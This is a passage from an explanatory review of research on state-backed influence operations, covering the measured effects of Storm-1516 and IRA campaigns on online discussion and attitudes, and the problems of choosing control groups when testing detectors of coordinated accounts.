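| Posts on X with a story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points | +1.6 points (not significant) |
| Posts on X implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | No significant change | No significant change |
| Google searches with a story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points | +0.8 points |

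In the third and fourth weeks after the week of release, none of the measures differed significantly from its starting level. In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill rounds the main result to about 8 percent and says any marketing company would celebrate such a share. The share varied widely by story, and a few stories took up 10 or even 20 percent of the conversation.

X users mentioned Zelenskyy or Zelenska in about 75,000 posts a day, so 7.6 percent of an average week's posts is roughly 40,000. But the daily total ranged from about 15,000 to 570,000, so a story released in a quiet week could account for a large share with far fewer posts.

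To test whether the invented yacht purchases added to the corruption accusations against Zelenskyy or only replaced existing ones, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, classify a random sample of 40,000 posts as implying corruption, debunking such claims or doing neither. The share implying corruption rose from about 10 to 17 percent in the week the story was released. Most of the talk about the purchases therefore seems to have added to the existing accusations.

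This measure is less reliable than the keyword counts. Two research assistants checked 299 of the posts, and the model's labels matched their final labels for 73 percent of them. When the model labelled a post as implying corruption, it was usually right, but it found only 58 percent of the posts that the assistants put in that category. It often missed posts whose meaning depended on a picture or an earlier message. If it detected a blunt claim about a Bugatti more easily than a vaguer insinuation, it would have exaggerated the rise.

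The Google results show that interest spread beyond people posting on X. They do not measure belief, because someone who hears that Zelenskyy bought a Bugatti may search to check whether it is true. Google Trends also provides relative scores rather than numbers of searches, so nobody can convert the 5.3 points into a count of people.

Fake accounts do not seem to have produced the rise. When Warren and colleagues removed posts by the fifth of users with the fewest followers, who are more likely to be bots, the effects stayed the same or grew. Viginum had also found no widespread use of bots to promote Storm-1516's stories. But the keyword counts include posts by influencers whom the operation paid and by people arguing that a story was false. They also count posts rather than people, so a few very active users could account for much of the increase.

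The model also assumes that nothing else changed the conversation in the same week. This assumption is safe for a word like "Cartier" but weaker for talk of corruption in general, which sometimes rose when Storm-1516 had released nothing. Operators might well choose to release a story when Zelenskyy was already under attack, and the story's estimated effect would then include part of a rise that would have happened anyway.

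Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, but posts that debunked accusations of corruption made up less than 0.4 percent of the conversation. Posts supporting the accusations outnumbered them by more than 27 to one. The model classified posts by their text alone, so it probably missed some that linked to a fact-check without comment.

No single story held people's attention for long, and the operators kept people talking about the subject by releasing new ones. The researchers compare this to giving a patient repeated doses of medicine. They estimate that accusations of corruption took up about 10 percent more of the conversation over the 78 weeks than they would have otherwise. In absolute terms, the increase is only about one percentage point, because a rise of 6.8 points in 11 of the weeks averages just under 1 point over all 78.

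They also suggest that if the operation's other stories did equally well, it influenced 7 to 10 percent of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. That is much less certain, because the 11 stories were only 17 percent of the operation's known output and all of them concerned a world-famous couple. There is also no complete list of Storm-1516's stories, and those that attracted little attention are the most likely to be missing from the known output.

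### Looking for changes in attitudes

Studies of the effects on individuals have been much less encouraging for operators. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Gregory Eady and colleagues studied the IRA's effect on the 2016 election. They surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names, in April 2016, in late October and after the election. They also collected the posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion in total, and used Twitter's list to identify the IRA's posts.

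Extrapolating from their sample, the researchers estimate that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one of the IRA's posts. Most of this exposure came from unwitting amplifiers, ordinary accounts that retweeted the IRA to their followers. By election day, retweets accounted for 75 to 80 percent of exposure.

About 15 people, or 1 percent of the participants, received 70 percent of the exposures, and the top 10 percent received 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of IRA posts was zero, which is more informative because the average depends so heavily on a few people.

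Survey respondents gave their opinions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also said where they, Trump and Clinton stood politically. Eady's group compared each person's earlier and later answers, then tested whether people with more IRA posts in their feeds had changed differently. The group found no meaningful relationship between exposure to those posts and issue positions, perceived polarisation or voting.

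A result like this can simply mean that the study was too small, so the researchers calculated how large a relationship their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of issue positions, ideology and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers to a question had a standard deviation of 30 points on the 100-point scale, this would be a shift of 6 points.

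For the vote itself, their best estimate was that the IRA's posts reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The top of that interval is close to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. But the interval applies to Twitter users, who made up roughly a fifth of American adults, so the corresponding effect on the whole electorate would be much smaller.

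Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, had reached a similar conclusion from weaker data. They reused surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats, collected in October and November 2017 for another experiment. They used IRA account identifiers from Twitter to see which respondents had liked, retweeted or followed an IRA account, or had a friend who mentioned one. The surveys measured how people felt about the other party, how willing they were to have its members as relatives or colleagues, and how liberal or conservative they were. The researchers also checked how many political accounts people followed and how one-sided their choices were. None of the six measures changed significantly after contact with the IRA.

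Only 44 people in the main analysis first came into contact with an IRA account between the two surveys, while 1,106 did not. A simple comparison of groups this size has a standard error of √(1/44 + 1/1,106), or about 0.15 standard deviations, so it has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is larger than about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers' more elaborate model may have been somewhat more precise, but it could still easily have missed a modest change. They also found no effect in a longer analysis, from February 2016 to April 2018, which included 213 people who had come into contact with the IRA but had to rely on a single five-point question about ideology.

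The timing was also unfavourable, because by late 2017 the election was over and Twitter's suspensions had cut the number of IRA accounts active each day from about 300 to about 100. Bail and colleagues say they could not determine whether the IRA influenced the 2016 election. They also could not count IRA posts that people saw through a friend's retweet, because Twitter had deleted the retweets. They thought this gap was unlikely to matter, but Eady's group later found that retweets were the main way people saw IRA posts, so some of the 1,106 people in the comparison group may have seen them too.

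Both studies rely on what people say about themselves, and survey answers vary for trivial reasons, which makes a small change in opinion hard to detect. The researchers also knew which posts were available to people but not which ones they read, and counting unread posts as exposure usually makes a real effect look smaller. Neither study measured which subjects people were thinking about, though someone can start talking about immigration every day without changing their opinion of it.

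These people were also not randomly assigned to see the IRA's posts. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* points out that this selection confounds the results. It cites a working paper that found changes in the frequency and tone of people's tweets after IRA accounts contacted them, but that finding is only a correlation too.

Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of TikTok because planting covert propaganda on a real platform would be unethical. They recruited more than 8,500 Americans, warned them that they might see material from the Chinese government, and had them use the app for four minutes. One group saw a feed that included videos by pro-China influencers, another saw one that included Chinese state media, and a third saw only unrelated entertainment. The influencer videos made people more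 favourable to China, by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale for each extra minute watched, while state media made them slightly less favourable. Neither affected whether people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen.

The experiment shows that foreign propaganda can change opinions when it reaches people who did not seek it out. The researchers questioned participants immediately after the viewing, so we don't know how long the change lasts. On the real TikTok, influencers who post this kind of content appear in people's feeds relatively rarely, and many may be working for their own profit rather than for the Chinese state.

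### Preaching to the converted

The most natural explanation for the null results is that operations mostly reach people who already agree with them. In the study by Bail and colleagues, the people most likely to have interacted with IRA accounts were those who mainly followed politicians and commentators from their own side. In 2016 the IRA's posts were concentrated in the feeds of strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to vote for Trump. This explanation fits the evidence well for the IRA's direct effect on votes through Twitter.

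Warren and colleagues object that such studies measure only direct exposure. If a podcast host retells the yacht story, a listener who has never seen the operation's posts now knows it, but a study that searches people's feeds for those posts would count the listener as unexposed. If the story influenced both the exposed and the supposedly unexposed groups, comparing them would reveal little. The objection is sound, but it shows only that the studies could have missed an indirect effect, not that there was one.

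They also argue that an operation can affect policy without persuading anybody. Politicians watch what their supporters discuss, and research on Twitter has found that legislators tend to follow the public's choice of topics more than they shape it. If supporters seem to be talking about Zelenskyy's yachts, a politician may conclude that they oppose aid to Ukraine. Greene linked to the yacht story on X and wrote that anyone voting to fund Ukraine was funding a corrupt scheme, but no one has shown that the story changed a vote in Congress. The researchers note that support for Ukraine has fallen among Republican-leaning Americans and not among Democrats, though Republican politicians' own arguments could explain that just as well.

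The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the IRA's personas and Storm-1516's hired influencers were different operations in different years, and one may have failed where the other succeeded. Nearly everyone who posted about the Bugatti may also already have thought Zelenskyy was corrupt. In that case the operation would have persuaded hardly anyone, but it would still have given its sympathisers a new topic to discuss, which their representatives would then hear about. Counts of posts cannot settle whether this happened, because they don't show who wrote the posts or what those people had said before. The PNAS study is good evidence that an operation can change what people discuss, but the idea that this leads to a change in policy is still conjecture.

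Openly state-run media can influence the agenda too. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* traced how quotations spread between news outlets and found that Russia's Sputnik had more impact on European media overall than the American-funded RFE/RL, although RFE/RL had more in several countries, including Germany and France.

An operation may also benefit from its own reputation. Eady's group suggest that the IRA's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, giving them a reason to doubt the 2016 result and perhaps later ones. People still attribute domestic political activity to Russian bots. In October 2026 a rumour spread that strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced the bots. The viral claims involved Germany's AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots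 and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

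## How researchers build an organic control group

The claim that an account behaves like a Russian operator implies that ordinary accounts behave differently, so researchers need data on both. A takedown dataset covers only the operators. In Twitter's releases, *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* counts 23 state-backed operations, 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets from 2007 to 2021. Researchers can work out from these releases how often operators used a hashtag or replied to strangers, but not whether other people did so just as often.

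The choice of control group can change what researchers conclude about influence operators. In *Framing Influence*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Feehan (2026) searched English-language tweets for partisan terms. At least one such term appeared in 12.1 percent of tweets by Russian operators, compared with 2.9 percent for random American users, 9.4 percent for politically engaged Americans and 14.7 percent for members of Congress. A researcher who compared the operators only with random users might conclude that partisan language distinguishes operators from ordinary Americans, even though politically engaged Americans used it almost as often and members of Congress used it more.

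Researchers also use a control group to measure how often a *detector*, a program that tries to pick out operators, makes mistakes. They usually report its recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of operators that the detector catches, and researchers can calculate it from a list of known operators alone. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are operators, and to calculate it researchers also need innocent accounts that the detector might flag.

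Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are operators, depends heavily on how many innocent accounts the test includes. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of operators and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. In a test with 100 operators and 100 controls, it flags 80 operators and 2 innocent people, so its precision is about 98 percent. If the same 100 operators are among 100,000 accounts, it flags 80 operators and 1,998 innocent people, and its precision falls below 4 percent. When Feehan assumed that 0.1 to 1 percent of accounts were Russian operators, about 1 percent or fewer of the accounts flagged by a language-based detector were Russian. That detector was unusually handicapped because it was trained to tell groups of Americans apart, without any Russian accounts.

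### Random users and followers of politicians

The simplest control group is a random sample of users. Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) used random American users and a second group of politically engaged ones in *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*. Feehan reuses both groups and defines the engaged users as people who followed at least five political accounts.

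Most random users say little about politics, so a detector could distinguish operators from them just by recognising political talk. Comparing operators with people who follow politicians removes some of that advantage but does not match the subjects the two groups discuss. A politically engaged American might spend a month arguing about taxes while the operators post about police shootings.

The detector in this study judged posts by features such as their timing, length and links, and by how they related to what everyone else was posting. The researchers trained it on one month of an operation and tested it on later activity, using Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan operations on Twitter and a Russian one on Reddit. Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues report in a 2020 newspaper article, *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, that the method consistently distinguished operators'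 posts from those of normal users across 463 experiments.

The researchers found no fixed set of signs that identified every operation. The Venezuelan accounts were the easiest to detect because they retweeted only certain people and topics. The Russian accounts were the hardest, though their posts sometimes contained odd combinations, such as a national politician's name with a link to a local news site.

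Feehan used the same controls to test which Americans the Russian operators most resembled. A model based on word frequencies classed 46 percent of the operators' individual tweets as written by random users, 49 percent by engaged users and 5 percent by politicians. A similar model that combined each account's tweets classed 86 percent of the accounts as random users and 14 percent as engaged users. Which group the operators most resemble therefore depends partly on whether researchers compare individual tweets or whole accounts.

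### Legislators and academics

Random users are also weak controls because they have little to do with one another. Parties, campaigners and professional communities work in groups, as operators do. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, therefore compared ten state-backed operations with real communities whose members might also push a message together. They collected the accounts of 527 members of the US Congress, 568 members of the UK Parliament and 818 academic and professional security researchers.

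They also assembled 543 "random" accounts. They started with an account that had used a trending hashtag, picked an account it followed, and repeated that step from each new account. This procedure tends to reach popular accounts, because more people follow them, so the group is not a random sample of Twitter's users.

Their detector assessed the activity of a whole group rather than individual accounts. For each day or week, the researchers drew networks connecting accounts that behaved alike, for example two accounts that posted the same link within a minute of each other. They used six kinds of connection and took seven measurements of each network, such as the number of accounts and the average number of connections per account. The detector used the resulting 42 numbers to classify the activity as resembling an influence operation or not.

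The classifier had an F1 score of 0.98 on later activity by operations and communities in its training data. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. When neither the operation nor the legitimate community was in the training data, the score fell to 0.71. The classifier still caught 88 percent of the operations' activity, but its precision was only 0.60, so about four in ten of its alarms were false.

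Precision fell further, to 0.28, when legitimate examples outnumbered examples from the operations by nine to one instead of three to one. The detector had also trained on two operations rather than five, so the drop was not due to the change in proportions alone.

Some false alarms came from ordinary political events. The detector misclassified Congress as an influence operation around the State of the Union address in February 2019, and again when the president declared a national emergency that month. It also misclassified British MPs on Remembrance Sunday. On these days, many legislators retweeted the same posts and used the same hashtags. But for seven of the ten days with the most frequent errors, the researchers could find no event to explain them.

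The test had only four legitimate communities, which the researchers sampled repeatedly to reach the larger numbers. None consisted of activists, though Vargas and colleagues expect activists to behave much like the political groups in the test. The critics of the White Helmets, who summoned one another to reply to a tweet, would probably have been a harder test than a group of computer security experts.

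### People who discuss the same subject

Researchers can also choose controls by topic. Guo and Vosoughi (2022), in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Multimodal Dataset of State-Backed Information Operations on Twitter*, did this for 28 sets of operator accounts linked to 14 countries. For each month from March 2015 to December 2018, they identified the operators' 15 most important hashtags, using a score that split one point per tweet equally among its hashtags. They looked for the same hashtags in an Internet Archive collection containing a random 1 percent of tweets. They left out December 2017 because the archive had no data for that month.

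This gave them 667,803 control accounts but only about 1.35 million tweets, or roughly two per account. Two tweets may help researchers compare what people wrote about a subject, but show very little about how someone behaves over a year.

Guo and Vosoughi also removed control tweets whose text or images were identical to those in an operator's tweet. This prevents the same message from appearing under both labels, but it also removes exact copies posted by unwitting amplifiers, which are some of the hardest cases for a detector.

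By the time the researchers checked, Twitter had suspended 92,649 of the control accounts, about one in seven, and another 75,125 no longer existed. Twitter had not identified any of them as state-backed, and the researchers presume the accounts disappeared for other reasons. Still, a group with so many suspended accounts does not represent normal users well.

*Troll and divide* used both random and matched controls. It compared tweets by Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan operators with a random sample of American tweets, and then with American tweets that used the Russian operators' 20 most frequent hashtags. One of those hashtags was #PJNET, which belonged to a conservative network that the IRA had joined and promoted, so the matched controls may include some accounts that the IRA had boosted. The researchers excluded retweets to compare only what people wrote themselves.

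When an operation harasses people, matching controls by target can matter more than by hashtag. *Datasheet for “Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations”* (2024) describes control data made up of other replies to the targeted users during limited periods. Those users may also attract plenty of genuine anger.

### Controls that may not be innocent

All these designs assume that accounts outside a platform's list are innocent. Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020) tried to allow for the possibility that some are not in *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks*, which studied the 2017 French presidential election. They began with 3,151 known operator accounts that had posted in English or French. They then drew 5,000 presumed innocent accounts that had tweeted about the election in English, 5,000 that had done so in French and 5,000 chosen without regard to subject.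 They also included 20 mainstream media accounts, which they could safely treat as genuine.

The researchers then tried to label 100 of the English-language accounts by hand. They judged 24 to be operators and 31 to be genuine. They discarded the other 45, either because Twitter had suspended the account or because even experts could not confidently classify it from its profile and current tweets.

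They then used rules based on reported operator behaviour to estimate how likely each account was to be an operator. They labelled any account with a likelihood of at least 70 percent as an operator example. This changed the label of roughly 30 percent of the accounts that had discussed the election and 15 percent of the others.

The researchers used such rules because, without them, the detector's most important clue was the Serbian language. More than half of the known operator accounts came from a Serbian operation, so language helped distinguish the two groups, but it would be useless for finding operators in a French election.

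With the rules, the detector reached 96 percent precision and 79 percent recall. But the rules also determined which accounts counted as innocent in the test. They had often excluded genuine users who behaved like operators from the control group, so the detector wasn't tested on those users and its precision is probably overstated.

Smith and colleagues also tested the detector on accounts spreading or discussing financial allegations against Emmanuel Macron. Its precision was 82 to 85 percent, compared with 63 percent for flagging accounts at random. Botometer and a similar tool, Bot Sentinel, did no better than chance. Nobody had a full list of the operators, so the researchers used membership in the communities promoting the allegations as a proxy. Macron's sincere opponents could therefore be labeled as operators, and flagging them could count as correct.

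| Study | Control group | What it holds constant | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Random Americans, and Americans who follow political accounts | Country and period; for the followers, interest in politics | Worked across operations; Russia hardest, Venezuela easiest |
| Vargas and colleagues | Legislators, security researchers, and accounts found through a trending hashtag and follows | Period; for legislators and researchers, membership of a real community | F1 of 0.98 for familiar groups, 0.71 for new ones |
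| Guo and Vosoughi | Users of the operators' top hashtags | Subject and month | Preliminary analysis only; no detector tested |
| Smith and colleagues | Accounts discussing the French election, and accounts chosen without regard to subject | For two-thirds of the accounts, subject and language | 96% precision overall, 82–85% within one discussion |

These results can't be used to rank the detectors, because one classified posts, another groups and a third accounts. Changes within a study are more informative. In Vargas and colleagues' study, most of the loss came from false alarms about legitimate communities. Smith and colleagues' fall in precision is harder to interpret, because they changed both the accounts in the test and the rule for identifying operators.

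### Same hashtag, same day

Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, tried to make matched controls available for many operations at once. They wanted accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time but did not belong to the operation. Their data cover 26 campaigns that the platform, evidently Twitter, had attributed to 16 state actors. They repeated the same procedure for each campaign:

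1. They gathered all the hashtags that the operators had used.
2. They searched for other accounts that had used one of those hashtags on the same date as an operator.
3. They downloaded up to 100 of each control account's posts from that date, whatever the subject.
4. They gave the operator and control data the same format, and replaced account names and other identifying details with codes.

If an operator used #election on 10 September 2019, for example, anyone else who used it that day could become a control. The procedure produced about 303,000 control accounts and more than 13 million posts.

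The third step corrects a problem with earlier hashtag-based controls, which included only posts on the chosen subject. Operators' histories also contain small talk, such as Jenna Abrams's puppy videos and morning greetings. If the controls contain only political posts, a detector may wrongly treat a greeting as a sign of an operator.

The researchers measured how well the controls covered each operation's activity:

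| What the operators did | Median share covered by controls | Lowest and highest campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts they mentioned, replied to or reposted | 17% | 3% and 58% |
| Hashtags they used | 31% | 3% and 73% |
| Dates on which they posted | 44% | 15% and 84% |

In a typical campaign, the controls had interacted with only about one in six of the accounts the operators had contacted. One Iranian campaign had the lowest coverage of both accounts and hashtags. Some hashtags may have interested only the operators, so low coverage does not necessarily mean that the search failed. But a detector could still learn to recognise people and subjects that appear only in the operators' data or only in the controls' data.

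### What hashtag matching misses

Researchers may find no suitable controls for operators who use no hashtags. The accounts that quoted Doppelgänger's posts in October 2026 added no text, so researchers using this method would have had no hashtags to search for.

Popular hashtags cause the opposite problem by attracting people who have little in common with the operation's audience. They also favour users who post constantly, because those users have more chances to use the right tag on the right day. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* found that, in data from the 2018 US midterm elections, very active accounts were over-represented in samples based on the volume of posts. These accounts were also more prone than likely voters to behave suspiciously and share low-credibility information.

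Some of the controls may be spammers. Seckin and colleagues give the example of an operator who used #crypto. A spammer's accounts for manipulating cryptocurrency prices could enter the control group through the same hashtag. If a detector correctly flagged these accounts as coordinated, each would count as a false positive. Whether that is fair depends on the detector's purpose, because the accounts are deceptive but do not belong to the state operation.

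The histories also differ in length because the data include everything the operators posted, sometimes over many years, but only short periods for individual controls. In the Cuban campaign, the average operator account has about 9,500 posts and the average control about 45. A detector could separate the two groups almost perfectly by counting posts, but it would be detecting only a difference in how the researchers collected the data. Seckin and colleagues suggest selecting operators and controls that were active at similar times, which would reduce the problem but leave fewer accounts to study.

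A complete history can also include posts unrelated to an operation. If operators hijack an account, its real owner's earlier posts carry the operator label too. Had a platform released Coolture's full history, years of posts about Philippine culture would have been labeled as Chinese propaganda. Researchers could exclude posts from before the takeover if they knew its date, but a takedown dataset may not include it.

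Seckin and colleagues acknowledge that what makes a good control group is "debatable". Sharing a hashtag shows that someone joined a discussion, but not whether they ignored the operators, argued with them or helped them.

### Why the data are old

Researchers collected the data for these control groups through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets one program obtain data from another. Twitter ended affordable access to the API in 2023. According to Seckin and colleagues, collecting new data on influence operations then became prohibitively expensive. The operators' data they had used also stopped being publicly available, which is why their paper does not name the platform.

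The change also made some existing datasets less useful. Guo and Vosoughi published identification numbers and other details for the tweets and accounts they had found, and advised anyone who wanted a fuller picture of the users to download those users' timelines through the API. Without affordable access, other researchers cannot easily do this. Seckin and colleagues avoided the problem by releasing the posts themselves, but they anonymised the data, which makes it harder to check whether a control account later turned out to belong to an operator.

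Research published in 2026 still relies on data from before the change. For the dissertation, Feehan combined Twitter's Russian data with the controls from Alizadeh and colleagues, which end in 2019. The newest posts in the 26 campaigns date from 2020.

Researchers can still obtain recent posts on a particular subject. In 2026 Warren and colleagues published their counts of posts on X about Zelenskyy from 2023 and 2024, and another group analysed coordinated accounts in the discussion of the war between Israel and Hamas. But neither study provides a platform's list of operators together with matched controls for many campaigns, as the dataset from Seckin's group does.

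Researchers can also work with a platform directly. Stanford's *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?* describes a collaboration with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that let researchers examine nearly 50 deceptive networks active during the 2020 US elections. Such a partnership can offer information that outsiders never see, but it depends on the company's cooperation. The European Union's Digital Services Act may also give outside researchers access, which Feehan lists among the Act's main tools.

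The scores are harder to trust when the data is old. Alizadeh and colleagues found that their detectors performed worse the further ahead they predicted, even within data from 2015 to 2018. Operators change their methods, and ordinary users change what they talk about. Researchers cannot use controls from 2019 to estimate how often a detector would now flag a real person who used a chatbot to polish a political post.

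## Why unwitting amplifiers undermine the comparison

Even with fresh data, researchers would have to decide whom to compare the operators with. Seckin and colleagues call the choice "debatable" because organic accounts can be both targets of an operation and, as Starbird argues, collaborators in it. Their control accounts must share the operators' topics and dates without belonging to the operation, but this rule does not separate collaborators from people who merely discuss the same subjects.

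Under that rule, an American who retweeted @TEN_GOP every day in October 2016 could qualify as a control. So could someone who argued about the election on the same days but never saw a @TEN_GOP post. The released data label both people's posts only as control posts. Papers that still use these 26 datasets include *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) and *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026).

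### Controls that the operation has already changed

A control group is often meant to show what would have happened without the operation, which it can do only if the operation did not affect the controls. Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's outcome depends on what happened to other people. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fertiliser that spills from one plot of an agricultural experiment into the next.

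In an experiment in Kenya, the choice of controls changed the answer. Researchers picked villages at random and gave about $400 to half of the households in each. Three years later, the recipients were consuming an average of $235 a month, which was $47 more than their neighbours who had received nothing but only $18 more than households in other villages. The neighbours make a poor baseline because the programme seems to have left them worse off.

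A control user who shares the operators' hashtags may have read IRA posts without ever following or retweeting an IRA account, because most people who saw those posts saw them through ordinary accounts' retweets. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats this kind of spillover as normal on social networks, where users who see more of some content may share it with people outside the experiment. Operators want their content to spread this way.

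In a hypothetical example, a slogan appears in 40 percent of operators' posts, 20 percent of posts by people who have seen the operation's posts, and 5 percent of posts by people who have not. Researchers who compare operators with unexposed people would find a gap of 35 points. But if 30 percent of their control group has seen the operation's posts, and everyone posts equally often, the slogan appears in 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 percent of the control group's posts, and the measured gap falls to 30.5 points.

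More generally,

measured gap = (*O* − *U*) − *p*(*E* − *U*)

where *O*, *E* and *U* are the rates for operators, exposed people and unexposed people, and *p* is the exposed share of the controls. The more people an operation reaches and the more it changes them, the more ordinary its own accounts look. If it got every control to talk exactly as its operators do, there would be no gap left to measure. The error can also run the other way. If the slogan annoyed people and they avoided it, *E* would be lower than *U*, and the controls would exaggerate the gap.

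However, the operation may not have caused the 15-point difference between exposed and unexposed people. The IRA approached people who already resembled its personas, and many of them might have used the slogan anyway. In that case, 5 percent is also the wrong baseline, because it comes from people unlike those the IRA approached.

There is some evidence that contact with coordinated accounts changes how people post. In *Coordinated Activity Modulates the Behavior and Emotions of Organic Users*, Dey, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) studied about 3.5 million tweets on the Gaza conflict from September to the start of November 2023. They used an algorithm to identify 1,034 accounts that behaved alike, for instance by sharing the same links. After ordinary users had retweeted or replied to these accounts three times, their own tweets expressed more fear, sadness and pessimism. But the war began on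 7 October, during this period, so people's tweets would probably have become more fearful anyway. The researchers did not subtract the change among the 1.3 million users who had no contact with these accounts, and they did not link the accounts to a state.

An operation may also affect people who never see its posts. Starbird and colleagues hypothesize that the IRA's accounts altered the norms and connections of the communities they joined, and so changed how other members behaved. If they are right, a heavily targeted community may have no unaffected members to serve as a baseline.

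### Choosing controls by the operation's own hashtags

Matching by hashtag worsens the problem when the hashtag spread because of the operation. Suppose the operators in the invented example coined the slogan and turned it into a hashtag. Most people who use the hashtag would then have seen the operation's posts, directly or through others, so the researchers would be drawing their baseline largely from people the operation had influenced. The exposed share of the controls might be 80 percent instead of 30. The slogan would then appear in 17 percent of control posts, and the measured gap would shrink to 23 points.

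How serious this is depends on the hashtag. #BlackLivesMatter existed before the IRA took an interest in it, and most of its users would have used it anyway. People probably use a general tag such as #election without any influence from operators. But Seckin and colleagues searched for every hashtag that the operators had used, so their controls may have started using a hashtag either because of the operators or independently of them, and the data do not show which.

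Such a search also misses people whom a campaign has driven away. According to Starbird and colleagues, the organised replies to supporters of the White Helmets worked partly by intimidating them into silence. A search of tweets from 2018 will miss someone who stopped tweeting about the group in 2017. Researchers who drew their controls from the remaining conversation might conclude that ordinary people were mostly hostile to the White Helmets, even though the campaign had helped create that impression by silencing supporters.

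Researchers who look for coordination without control accounts face a similar difficulty, because they have to decide how often people would act together by chance. Iannucci and colleagues test whether pairs of accounts act closer together in time than a statistical baseline would predict, and they tried four baselines. One spreads all actions evenly over the period, so ordinary daily routines can look like coordination. Another draws each account's times from those of all the accounts that shared the same item, so people who pick up a viral post at the same moment, including unwitting amplifiers, do not look suspicious. But if the operators caused the burst of sharing, their own timing becomes part of that baseline. For most of the behaviours studied, the choice of baseline changed how detectable an operation appeared.

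### Reach that the operation supplied

An operation can boost a control account that never shared any of the operation's posts. The IRA retweeted so many outside accounts around the 2016 election that a control group drawn from American political conversation at the time very likely contains some of them. If researchers compare how many retweets operators and controls receive, the boosted accounts' totals include retweets by the IRA. Researchers can easily subtract those with a takedown dataset, but it is much harder to subtract the followers who discovered an account through an IRA retweet, or those followers' later retweets of the account.

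Boosting makes ordinary accounts more successful than they would otherwise have been, which makes the operators look less exceptional by comparison. Sometimes this error only makes a finding too conservative. Linvill and Warren found that the IRA had boosted unusually small accounts, but they used follower counts from long after the boosting. Any followers the IRA had brought in would have made those accounts look larger, so the real difference in size was probably greater than the one they measured.

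### Operators among the controls

Some control accounts may be run by operators whom the platform missed. Starbird's group published a paper on Black Lives Matter and only later recognised that some of the accounts in it belonged to the IRA. Those accounts had passed as ordinary participants, and some had been quite influential in the conversation.

Researchers now usually start from a platform's list, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) built a detector from Twitter's data on operations from six countries. They warn that Twitter's way of identifying operators is opaque and that Twitter may have misclassified some accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, add that takedowns are biased towards what platforms can already detect. Telegram, the messaging service they study, publishes no takedown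 data.

A few missed operators hardly affect an average. If 2 percent of the controls in the slogan example were operators, the measured gap would fall only from 30.5 to 29.9 points. The problem is worse when the platform misses a particular kind of operator. It catches careless operators who all log in from the same machines, while careful ones stay in the control group. A detector trained on these labels learns to flag the careless operators and ignore the careful ones, who most need finding.

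A platform may also remove a sincere activist by mistake. Researchers who use its removals as labels will then count it as a success when their detector flags similar activists. Labelling accounts by hand does not avoid the problem. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, cite evidence that people too readily believe an account is a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

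### What happens to a detector's score

Amplifiers are the organic accounts that a detector is most likely to flag by mistake. Luceri and colleagues' detector links accounts that retweet the same tweets, share the same links, use the same sequence of hashtags, post similar text or quickly retweet the same users. It depends on genuine users acting independently, but a loyal follower of an operator account will share many of the same tweets and links as the operation's other accounts.

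Fast forwarding is also an unreliable sign of an operation. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected posts from 195 public Telegram channels during the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025, and one forward in ten came within roughly two minutes of the original. A tight cluster of similar accounts doesn't prove there is an operation either. Iannucci and colleagues found that their search methods nearly always returned a group whose members acted together more than chance would explain, even when the methods had failed to find the operation.

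Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a platform runs a detector on a million accounts:

| | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 |
| Amplifiers | 100,000 | 15% | 15,000 |
| Bystanders | 895,000 | 1% | 8,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 27,950 |

Only 4,000 of the 27,950 flagged accounts, or 14.3 percent, are operators. Amplifiers make up a tenth of all accounts but 63 percent of the false positives.

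If the researchers had used only bystanders as controls when they tested the detector, they would have seen it flag 1 percent of them and assumed the same rate for all 995,000 people who are not operators. That gives 9,950 false positives, so they would have predicted that 4,000 of 13,950 flagged accounts, or 28.7 percent, would be operators. This prediction would be twice the detector's actual precision in use.

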